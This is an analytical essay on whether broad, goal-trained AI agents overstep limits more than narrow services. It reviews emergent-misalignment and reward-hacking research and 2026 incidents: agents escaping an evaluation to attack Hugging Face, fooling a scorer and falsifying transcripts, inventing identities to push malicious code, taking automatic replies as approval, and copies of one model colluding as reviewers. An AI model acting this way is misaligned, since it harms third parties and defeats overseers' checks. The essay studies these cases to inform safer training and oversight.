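| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The driverless car scores at least as high as Claude with tools on everything except generality. It can kill someone, and its high efficacy score reflects that. But if a road is closed, the car can do little but wait, take another road or ask for human help. If a login page blocks Claude, it could respond in ways unrelated to its original job. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly say that specialized agents may cause serious problems in their own fields but are unlikely to affect many sectors at once. They warn that general agents may carry risks across system boundaries or behave unexpectedly in contexts nobody anticipated.

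They do not argue that generality and goal pursuit together remove the safety of specialization, and their scale of goal complexity would be a poor way to test that claim. They count a goal with a constraint, "achieve X without letting Y happen", as more complex than the same goal without one. An agent that can finish the chess article while staying off the library's server therefore handles a more complex goal than one that can only finish the article. A high score could reflect good judgment about limits as easily as a tendency to ignore them.

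### Where the premises are weakest

Missing abilities were only part of what made specialists safe. Drexler's translator may know almost everything and still be safe, because its task is bounded. Specialists can also do harm within their own jobs. In section 7.7, Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people while making conversations as long as possible. A chatbot can take up far too much of a lonely person's time without any abilities outside its task. A general model loses the protection against harm that requires abilities its job doesn't call for. How much that loss matters depends on how much of the total harm would have required those abilities.

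Another objection is that a model can have an ability without the means to use it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same foundation model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. For example, a general model with no browser can't visit the library's login page.

This is correct, but customers buy agent models largely for the tools, and even a seemingly modest set can let a model do a great deal. Bengio and colleagues observe that human hackers achieve a lot through the internet alone, so confining an AI to it is less restrictive than it sounds. They add that the head of an organization could now do the whole job remotely. Even an AI system on an isolated computer can influence the people who operate it.

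Drexler offers the best objection to the premise that goal training inclines a model to use whatever works. In section 7.5 he argues that humanlike skills don't imply humanlike goals. A system could apply curiosity, imagination and imitation to an unlimited range of bounded tasks without acquiring anything like a person's life goals. He attributes the opposite expectation to biology, as he does in his later essay on wanting.

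In section 7.6, he offers a fallback position in case he is wrong and open-ended training does produce an opaque agent with troublesome goals. Developers could still use its abilities to build compact systems that keep the general capacity to learn but lack the knowledge, skills and goals of a dangerous agent. He notes that extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it again from experience.

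The objection succeeds against the idea that a model will acquire lasting ambitions merely by becoming good at many things. But the premise that an agent will use whatever means work doesn't require such ambitions. To guess the library's password, an agent needs only to be working on the article and to have learned that getting past obstacles tends to be rewarded. As the date-repair example showed, whether it learns this depends on how attempts are scored. If the checker gives no credit to attempts that leave their scope, the same training could teach an agent to report the login page and stop. The premise is therefore true of some goal training, and developers have considerable influence over how much.

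In 2023, after language models had shown how much a system could learn without acting, Drexler wrote that incremental learning focused on particular tasks seemed less hazardous than gaining general knowledge and skills through extensive, general reinforcement learning. Today's agent models fall between these two cases because much of their knowledge comes from text. By his reasoning, reinforcement learning on a mixture like DeepSeek's should be riskier than brief training for one job, but less risky than learning everything by trial and error.

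The claim that the inclination carries over from one kind of work to another is perhaps the least well supported. A model that learned to edit tests in software training may have learned only a trick about tests, which wouldn't affect what it does with library passwords. When DeepSeek trained a model only on code and search, useful skills didn't transfer to other work, and a bad habit could also fail to transfer.

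However, varied training did transfer in DeepSeek's experiment, and general agents now get varied training. Good habits might spread the same way. For example, a model that loses credit for using stray passwords in software tasks may also leave them alone in an archive. The argument does not establish which habits transfer more readily, so the premise needs experimental support.

Outside limits work whatever the model is inclined to do. An agent with no network connection can't log in to the library's server, however persistent it is. But by the invented figures, such limits would have to be very reliable. If the broad, goal-trained model tries to overstep in 10% of blocked jobs and permissions stop 90% of those attempts, it still succeeds in 1% of blocked jobs. That is a hundred times the rate of the narrow system without goal training. To match that system, the permissions would have to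 stop 99.9% of attempts.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre sets an even stricter standard, that a guarantee about an autonomous system should give the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. Engineers can supply both for a brake or a valve by testing how often it fails. For a general agent, they would also have to know which routes to its goal it might find, and the agent may be better at finding them than they are.

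Combining abilities in one model also removes the boundaries between services, where people could have monitored the system. In section 9.7, Drexler describes monitoring a system by the services it calls. A system that organizes food production could reasonably call services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to one for synthesizing neurotoxins to put in food might trigger a warning. A general model can work on both problems inside one set of weights, without making any call that a monitor could see, though its commands and written plans still leave evidence.

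### Can breadth make a model safer?

A narrow optimizer can't avoid a harm that isn't represented in its data or objective. Suppose the publisher had used a simple program that collects documents by trying a list of common passwords on every login page it reaches. The program contains nothing about privacy, law or librarians, so it handles a login page like any other form. A general model has been trained on a great deal of text about what login pages are for and what people think of those who bypass them.

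Section 22 of Drexler's report develops this into a safety proposal. He suggests training AI systems to predict what people would approve of, using news, history, fiction, legal codes, advice columns and sitcoms. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "Almost everything ever written down is about people doing things", and about what others thought of them. Developers could also invite the public to invent cases that fool the system, and then train it on those cases.

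Such a model predicts whether people would approve of an event, so it doesn't have to foresee everything that might happen. If an agent plans to crash a power grid to profit from falling shares, the approval model only has to recognize that people would object. It should therefore be more useful against harm that is part of a plan than against accidents the plan doesn't mention. Drexler expected approval to be fairly easy to define for self-driving cars, but perhaps impossible for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

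In the invented figures, breadth made a model fifty times as likely to find an out-of-scope route. If understanding also cut the broad goal-trained model's chance of taking such a route by a factor of fifty, from 20% to 0.4%, the joint chance would be 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002, the same as for the narrow goal-trained system. Any larger cut would make the broad model safer. Breadth can therefore increase or reduce the risk, depending on how strongly it affects each factor.

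But a model can predict disapproval without being influenced by it. If its training had rewarded only finished articles, it could correctly predict that the librarian would object and log in anyway. It could even use the prediction to avoid getting caught. Drexler proposed approval models as components that would guide and constrain the choices of agents. Knowledge of human norms in an agent's own weights gives much less protection, unless training has also made that knowledge guide what the agent does.

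Breadth may make that connection easier to train. A developer who wants a narrow program to leave private files alone has to specify which files are private, case by case. A model that already represents the concept of privacy might generalize correctly from a few hundred examples. This seems the best reason to doubt the argument's conclusion, because it gives breadth a safety benefit that narrow programs can't easily match. The result still depends on the quality of the later training.

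### An experiment to separate breadth from goal training

Researchers could test the argument by varying breadth and goal training separately while keeping skill at the task equal. One version would work like this:

1. Choose a task that a narrow model can learn from scratch, such as repairing short programs in one language.
2. Train two narrow models on material for that task alone. One copies worked examples, and the other goes through reinforcement learning on the results of its attempts.
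3. Train two copies of a broad base model in the same two ways.
4. Stop each model's training when it can repair, say, 70% of ordinary programs.
5. Give all four models the same tools, instructions and permissions.
6. Block the proper way to finish a repair, and leave a harmless out-of-scope route open. For example, a folder that belongs to another team could contain a decoy password.
7. Record separately whether each model finds the password and whether it uses it.

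Equal skill matters because a weaker model would run into more obstacles and so have more occasions to look for a way around them. A stronger model might overstep less often because it needed less help. If the models aren't matched for skill, researchers could mistake either effect for a difference in the models' inclination to overstep.

In a second round, the researchers could put the password in every model's instructions and state that it belongs to someone else. No model would then need breadth to find it, so any remaining difference would come from what the models do with it. Comparing the two rounds would show whether a broad model oversteps more because it finds more ways to do so or because it is more likely to use the ones it finds.

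If the factors multiply, goal training should raise the rate of overstepping by the same factor in narrow and broad models. In the invented table, it raises the rate by a factor of 20 in both, from 0.0001 to 0.002 in narrow models and from 0.005 to 0.1 in broad ones. A smaller factor for broad models would suggest that breadth brings some restraint, while a larger one would suggest that goal training makes better use of abilities when a model has more of them.

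The low rates would make the experiment expensive. To be 95% confident that a model oversteps in no more than one blocked job in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 runs with no overstepping. Results from the narrow models would also be hard to interpret. A model trained only on programs may be unable to read a notice saying that a folder belongs to another team. If it opens the folder, it has gone beyond its scope without disregarding a limit it could recognize.

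Researchers could also train another pair of models with a penalty for leaving the task's scope, to test whether goal training itself causes the trouble or only careless scoring does. Another test would be to train models on software and give them blocked archive searches, to see whether persistence, or respect for limits, carries over to different work.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the full comparison, but published experiments cover parts of it. Michaud and colleagues varied breadth in their puzzle experiment, but the networks had no obstacles to get around. DeepSeek varied the environments used in reinforcement learning, but compared how well the resulting models used unfamiliar tools, not whether they respected limits. DeepSeek's specialist models would be a convenient starting point for the broad half of the comparison, but researchers would have to train the narrow models from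 scratch.

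## What experiments and incidents show about trained general agents

Researchers can now check two premises of the argument against evidence. One is that behavior learned in one kind of work carries over to others. Several groups have studied this by training models on a narrow task and testing them on different ones. The other is that a general agent will use abilities from outside its task's domain to reach an assigned goal. Most of the evidence on this comes from security tests that went wrong in 2026.

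### Training on bad code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people, a wish for self-preservation, and a goal of taking over the world, none of which had appeared in the training examples. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly across many unrelated subjects.

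As a control, they trained another copy of the model on secure code, and it did not give such answers. This makes the result easier to interpret, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training. The size of the effect is less certain. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that a misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions picked afterward because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

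Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They had each model complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

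The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. The insecure-code version was 13.4 percentage points more misaligned on the unfinished sentences and 23.1 points more on a test of deception. Most of the open models did not show such a consistent effect. The table shows how many points worse each model's insecure-code version scored than its secure-code version in two training runs with different random seeds.

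| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No effect | No effect |

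Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 12, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. Since larger models also tend to know more and do more, this weakly suggests that breadth helps bad conduct spread, but the researchers did not compare a broad model with a narrow one of equal size. The models that behaved best at the start also deteriorated most, even after allowing for size. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which has had only pre-training, is as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 but was affected less in both runs.

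Schreiber and Goldstein regard emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding skill after eight of about 40 training steps, but still behaved about as well as its counterpart trained on secure code. The wider misconduct came afterward. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

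Early stopping should help a company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples and can see when the model has learned the job. It is harder to apply to reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of varied tasks, where the model never finishes learning any single skill. It also didn't always remove the problem. On prompts designed to bring out bad behavior, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

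### How robust the spread is

Other groups have found the effect easy to produce but hard to explain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning and then seemed to recover after only a few good examples. The recovery depended largely on the length of the replies in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back. Some apparent changes in a model's character may therefore be responses to surface features of the examples.

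In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a model may answer one unrelated question badly and the next well. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly from its internal activity on those questions before the narrow training. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out tendencies the model already had. The subject of the training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed about 42% misalignment after training on medical data and none after training on insecure code.

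*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a single rate of bad answers can also mix up several things. If a fine-tuned model gives bad answers in 10% of cases, some may be answers the original model would also have given, and others may concern the subject it was trained on. Only the rest show bad behavior spreading beyond that subject. The paper's benchmark measures the change from the original model in eight kinds of misconduct, and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. According to the paper, nobody has yet settled why the effects of narrow training spread at all.

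So conduct carries over with some models and some training, and researchers can't yet predict which. These experiments also used fairly simple training, in which the models mostly learned from example answers. The tests scored what the models wrote. None of the models had to get past an obstacle, so the results provide little evidence about goal pursuit.

### When the narrow lesson is reward hacking

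In a 2025 experiment closer to agent training, Taylor and colleagues taught models to exploit their scoring, as in the date program with the copied test answers. The training material was not itself harmful, but Schreiber and Goldstein report that it still led to wider misalignment. The effect was stronger in larger models and weak or absent in two Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. This result matters more for general agents than the one on insecure code, because pass-or-fail scoring can reward shortcuts unintentionally. No responsible developer sets out to teach a model to write flawed programs.

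In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the question in the company's production coding environments. They also reported that reward hacking spread to other behavior, and that describing the training task differently reduced the spread.

Tan and colleagues (2025) studied a remedy of this kind, called inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behavior. For the date program, the developer might write that any way of passing the tests is acceptable, including copying the answers. The model still learns the shortcut, but because taking it now follows the instructions, the model is less likely to learn to disregard instructions in general. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, inoculation cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

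If a sentence in the prompt can determine whether the effects of the same training spread to other behavior, then the spread can't be a direct result of the rewarded actions. The model also generalizes from what those actions meant in context. Developers can therefore easily influence what a broad model learns from its training by changing that sentence, which probably wouldn't work on a narrow program that can't read it.

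Inoculation suppresses the behavior without removing it from the model, and well-chosen prompts can bring much of it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites further warnings. In one set of experiments, on other kinds of bad behavior, inoculation made two of six models more likely to comply with direct requests for the conduct it was supposed to prevent. Another study found that three remedies in production use lowered the rate of misalignment but made the remaining misalignment depend on particular triggers, some of them innocent prompts.

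Distillation, which DeepSeek and Zhipu use to merge their specialist models, can also transfer habits. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding by Cloud and colleagues that misalignment passes from teacher model to student model. If the coding specialist had learned to tamper with tests, the merged model, which can also search the web and run a computer, might acquire that habit along with the coding skill.

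There is less evidence that good conduct spreads in the same way. The repeated recoveries in *An Emergent Mirage* suggest that a narrow set of good examples can repair a model's behavior more widely, but those recoveries reversed damage the researchers had just done. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does not claim that narrow fine-tuning can make a model behave better than it did before.

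### Cheating on security tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has checked its own tests for misconduct by AI agents that nobody had prompted to cheat. In its cybersecurity evaluations, a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden sequence of characters, while staying within a stated scope and set of rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any shortcut to the goal that goes outside that scope or breaks the rules.

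Every model that AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. Common methods included looking for solutions online and attacking computers other than the target, sometimes the one the model was running on. An automated monitor counted the attempts but missed some, so the true rates are probably higher. When asked afterward, the models described their behavior as wrong less than half the time.

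AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. It infers that the details of training, including alignment training, matter as well as raw capability. This supports treating a model's inclination to overstep as separate from its ability to do so. But capability on hacking tests doesn't measure how general a model is, and all the models AISI names are general ones with broadly similar training. The finding therefore doesn't show that a specialist would cheat as often. AISI adds that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because a more capable model can find shortcuts that do more damage and are harder to detect.

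### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

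OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program by using one specified flaw. The instructions allowed no other method. In an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs, however, agents could not break in using the specified flaw, a problem the benchmark's makers had not intended. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. For the tests, OpenAI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

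Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents eventually used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their answers would be checked, not to get the answers. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. They did not submit it because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had got it. Much of the work on the board went into fooling this check, and the attack grew out of that work. But OpenAI had never set up such a check, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answer it already had.

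METR had AI analysts read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main reason for joining for about 60 of them. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

This is strong behavioral evidence of goal pursuit. The agents kept working toward one goal for days, changed methods when one failed, and treated the rules of the test as an obstacle. Their behavior also helps show what the goal was. An agent pursuing only the answer would have stopped once it had it. These agents carried on because they were trying to pass the test, which is what outcome-based training rewards.

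METR found that the agents often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was unintended, and one noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Only a few held back. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. A broad model's ability to recognize limits on what it should do could in principle make it safer than a narrow program, but that ability had little effect here.

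The case is weaker as evidence about breadth. The agents' task was to break into software, so a specialist hacking system would also have had the most dangerous ability they used. But the attack also required abilities that a specialist might have lacked, such as reading a research paper, drawing a conclusion about the scorer from it, guessing that another company's servers might hold useful information, and searching the internet for a way in. METR's investigation did not compare the agents with a specialist, so nobody knows how far one would have got.

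Not every agent needed the breadth to find the route. One agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them on the board, and later found a first way in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off soon joined. In the two-step formula, the board raised the chance of finding an out-of-scope route to nearly 1 for every agent reading it, and the agents then took the route far more often than the 20% in the invented example.

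It is harder to say how often agents went wrong overall. If OpenAI had started 20,000 agents, about the minimum for "tens of thousands", the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them. But METR studied records from agents that had used the message board. Agents that didn't use it may have stayed in scope or cheated in ways that left no trace on the board.

Poor containment explains much of what happened. In late June, before this run of tests, agents gained administrator access to the internal system that later carried the messages. OpenAI paused several evaluations, replaced the system with a fresh copy, and restarted on July 7. By the next day agents were exchanging messages again. A better barrier would have kept the agents' attempts from reaching Hugging Face, but the agents would still have made them, so poor containment doesn't explain why they tried.

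It is unclear whether reinforcement learning produced the persistence. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, and it could examine the internal model only through old transcripts. One researcher remarked that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they readily took assignments from strangers on the board. If so, a useful habit carried over into a setting where it did harm, but METR did not test this explanation.

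METR's methods add some uncertainty. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Agents had also falsified entries in around 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small trials of a way to fool the scorer.

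OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees on the main points. It describes the internal model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, says the models ran with reduced safeguards, and calls their actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

### Nineteen actions on the open internet

Later in July, AISI was running a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs in all, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting real-world harm.

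| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

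Off-task ability is much easier to see here than in the Hugging Face case. The job was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. Inventing colleagues, writing in their voices and wearing down a volunteer's objections require skill with people and language, which a program trained only to probe networks would not have. The agent used these abilities when the direct route failed. This is probably the clearest example so far of an agent using broad abilities to pursue a goal, although AISI, too, reports no comparison with a specialized system.

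According to AISI's explanation, the agent first kept looking for ways through a difficult task, and one way it found was deception, though it hadn't been told to deceive. Some of the conditions pushed it in that direction. An error in the prompt led some agents to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the scope of the test. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the error can't be the whole cause.

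The limits were also less explicit than they could have been. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not specify what they could and couldn't do on the internet. A human tester would hardly take permission to download tools as permission to deceive strangers, but breaking an unstated rule is weaker evidence that an agent disregards its limits than breaking a stated one. AISI also can't tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

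Of AISI's 122 runs, 112 had no recorded out-of-bounds actions. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't reliably estimate how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent, and the runs weren't independent, because a Mythos agent left public messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used.

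Some of the summer's other incidents are weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), for example, recounts that Anthropic's models gained access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had believed were closed off from the internet. If a model is instructed to attack a network and the test environment is mistakenly connected to real ones, it may attack a real company while doing what it was told, so such a case can be almost entirely a failure of containment.

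### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then used what it had learned to test GPT-6 Astra, before its release, and two of its predecessors in a simulated internet where they could do no harm. It recorded how often the models went outside the scope of their task and completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI again turned off the cyber classifiers.

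Help Net Security reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also made up identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then changed the prompt to limit the job to a list of local systems. Astra still sometimes completed attacks, and the lack of a stated limit can't explain the attacks in those runs.

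Of the three security cases, this one is the most informative about the models themselves, because AISI deliberately gave them the same kind of test and they couldn't reach any real system. But completing an attack requires both the inclination to try and the skill to finish. If Astra and Sol had each started an attack in a hypothetical 40% of runs, Astra would have needed to finish 73% of those attacks, and Sol 16%, to produce the observed rates. GPT-5.5's score of zero might reflect good conduct or lack of skill. The other 70.8% of Astra's runs weren't all free of misconduct, because a run could include fake identities or failed attempts without a completed attack.

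Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Its training seems to have taught it that some actions need permission, but not that it should wait for a real answer. A person answering these requests might have prevented some of the attacks by saying no, though the simulation could not show how many.

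AISI considers the most important limitation to be that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation, and might take liberties it wouldn't take with real people. AISI still considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, based on its review of the transcripts and on the earlier incidents, in which other models acted on the real internet. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behavior in the released product.

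OpenAI's tests rank the two newest models in the opposite order. According to company figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the choice of pre-training data to how it grades attempts in reinforcement learning, but warns that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what the results show.

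Both sets of results may be correct, since the tests differed in their tasks and perhaps in how much a model could gain by overstepping. If Astra learned to respect the limits in OpenAI's tests, that behavior did not carry over fully to AISI's. This is evidence against the hope that a broad model will generalize from a moderate number of examples of staying in scope. However, the evidence comes from only one model, and AISI has not reported how Astra would have behaved without the extra alignment training, when it might have attacked in half of the runs.

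Researchers would have to change the training to find out what it contributed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed ablation tests, in which a developer removes part of the training data and studies the effect on the model's behavior. For instance, a developer could leave out the tasks that have no legitimate solution, retrain the model, and see whether it still looked for the scorer. Only the companies that train these models can do this at full scale, unless they give outside researchers much deeper access than METR had at OpenAI.

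## One model in many roles and the loss of independent checks

A company that can't be sure an agent will do its job correctly, or stay within its assigned role, can have another system check the work. Specialized services would differ from one another, so one could notice what another had missed. This safety benefit is separate from the limits on what each service can do. If a single general model both does the work and reviews it, much of that benefit may disappear, even when every instance behaves well.

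### Drexler's case for checks

In section 12.8 of his report, Drexler describes how engineers handle complex systems. They analyze a design by several methods, compare rival proposals, send the design to outside reviewers, and have one team attack it while another defends it. These checks all depend on people or systems that are independent of one another. Drexler thought a world of services would supply this independence naturally, because developers would build many different task-focused systems. He contrasts this with an argument that several classic all-purpose agents would be effectively equivalent because of their shared knowledge, objectives and ways of making decisions. If so, a second agent would be little use as a check on the first.

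In Section 20, Drexler addresses the worry that AI systems would collude to deceive the people relying on them, and lists five conditions that make collusion easier and five that make it harder. Suppose a water company uses five instances of the same general model to rewrite its billing program. One plans the job, three write the code, and one reviews it.

| What matters | Makes collusion easier (A1–A5) | Makes collusion harder (B1–B5) | The water company's team |
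|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many | Five instances, one set of weights |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | One lenient reviewer is enough |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Same training, different instructions |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to all | Made once, and mostly hidden | Depends on the software around the model |
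| Common knowledge of these circumstances | Present | Absent | Each instance may guess that the others are copies |

The company can improve some of this without changing the model. It can start a fresh reviewer for each piece of code, hide the writers' messages from it, add more reviewers, and let any one of them block a release. Drexler recommends similar measures, including fixed systems that don't remember earlier problems and receive only the information they need. But he also wants the critics to be diverse, and extra reviewers add little if they would all reach the same decision.

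The lack of diversity also weakens his answer to the worst case. In a footnote, he considers nearly isolated superintelligent systems that infer that others like them exist and collude without exchanging messages. He replies that such systems would also infer that systems *unlike* themselves exist, including adversarial judges, and would conclude that deception was risky or infeasible. In the water company's team, this inference would be wrong because the judge is a copy too.

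Drexler's later essay on "open agencies" doesn't resolve this problem. It describes an arrangement in which some systems propose plans, others criticize them, and others carry them out, with diverse and independent monitoring throughout. Drexler adds that these are roles, and that large models of any ability could fill any or all of them. One model can easily fill separate roles, but separating them doesn't make the monitoring independent.

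### Shared blind spots and coordinated conduct

The reviewer can fail the water company in two different ways. Suppose the new program's payment links have a flaw. Each link takes the customer to the company's site, which then redirects them to whatever address the link contains. A criminal could write a link that begins at the real site and ends at a fake payment page.

The reviewer may pass this code because it misses the flaw for the same reason the writer did. This shared blind spot can arise without any instance intending it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model are less able to correct mistaken input from one another, so an error can pass from agent to agent as if it were sound.

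Or the reviewer may recognize the flaw and pass the code anyway, perhaps because both instances are trying to get the job marked as finished. Such coordination requires some shared aim. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents will cooperate outside their assigned scope, but a minority of those agents ran on a different model, and none had the job of reviewing the others. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether a reviewer would knowingly pass flawed code written by a copy of itself.

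The company could distinguish a blind spot from favoritism by planting known flaws in code and varying what it tells the reviewer about the author. A reviewer that misses the payment flaw regardless of what it is told has a blind spot. One that reports the flaw when told a stranger wrote the code, but passes it when told a copy of itself did, is showing at least favoritism. Hiding the author's identity would help with favoritism but not with a blind spot.

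### Three reviewers

Suppose the company uses three reviewers, each of which misses 10% of faults. A fault gets through only if all three miss it. If they miss faults independently, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so about 10 out of 10,000 faults get through.

Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from one blind spot that all three share. Then 5% of faults fall in the blind spot, and all three reviewers miss them. Each reviewer independently misses about 5.3% of the remaining faults, so all three miss the same one about 0.015% of the time. In total, all three miss about 5% of faults, or 500 in 10,000, fifty times as many as before. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each still misses 10%.

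Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. Ten independent reviewers would all miss a fault once in ten billion cases, but ten that share the blind spot would still miss 5% of faults.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a similar model. With probability *ρ*, all the agents at one step are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently. For the three reviewers,

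P(all miss) = *ρ* × 0.1 + (1 − *ρ*) × 0.001

In this model *ρ* is also the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. About 2.1% of faults get through at a correlation of 0.2, and about 5.1% at 0.5. Real errors don't follow such a simple pattern, but the formula gives a rough idea of what a measured correlation would mean for the water company.

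### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

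Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on their mistakes, as did more accurate models. Buying models from two companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

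Kim and colleagues also found that when they used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It inflated scores most for models from the same company or with the same design as the grader.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this bias more closely. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the researchers first subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

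similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The measure also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

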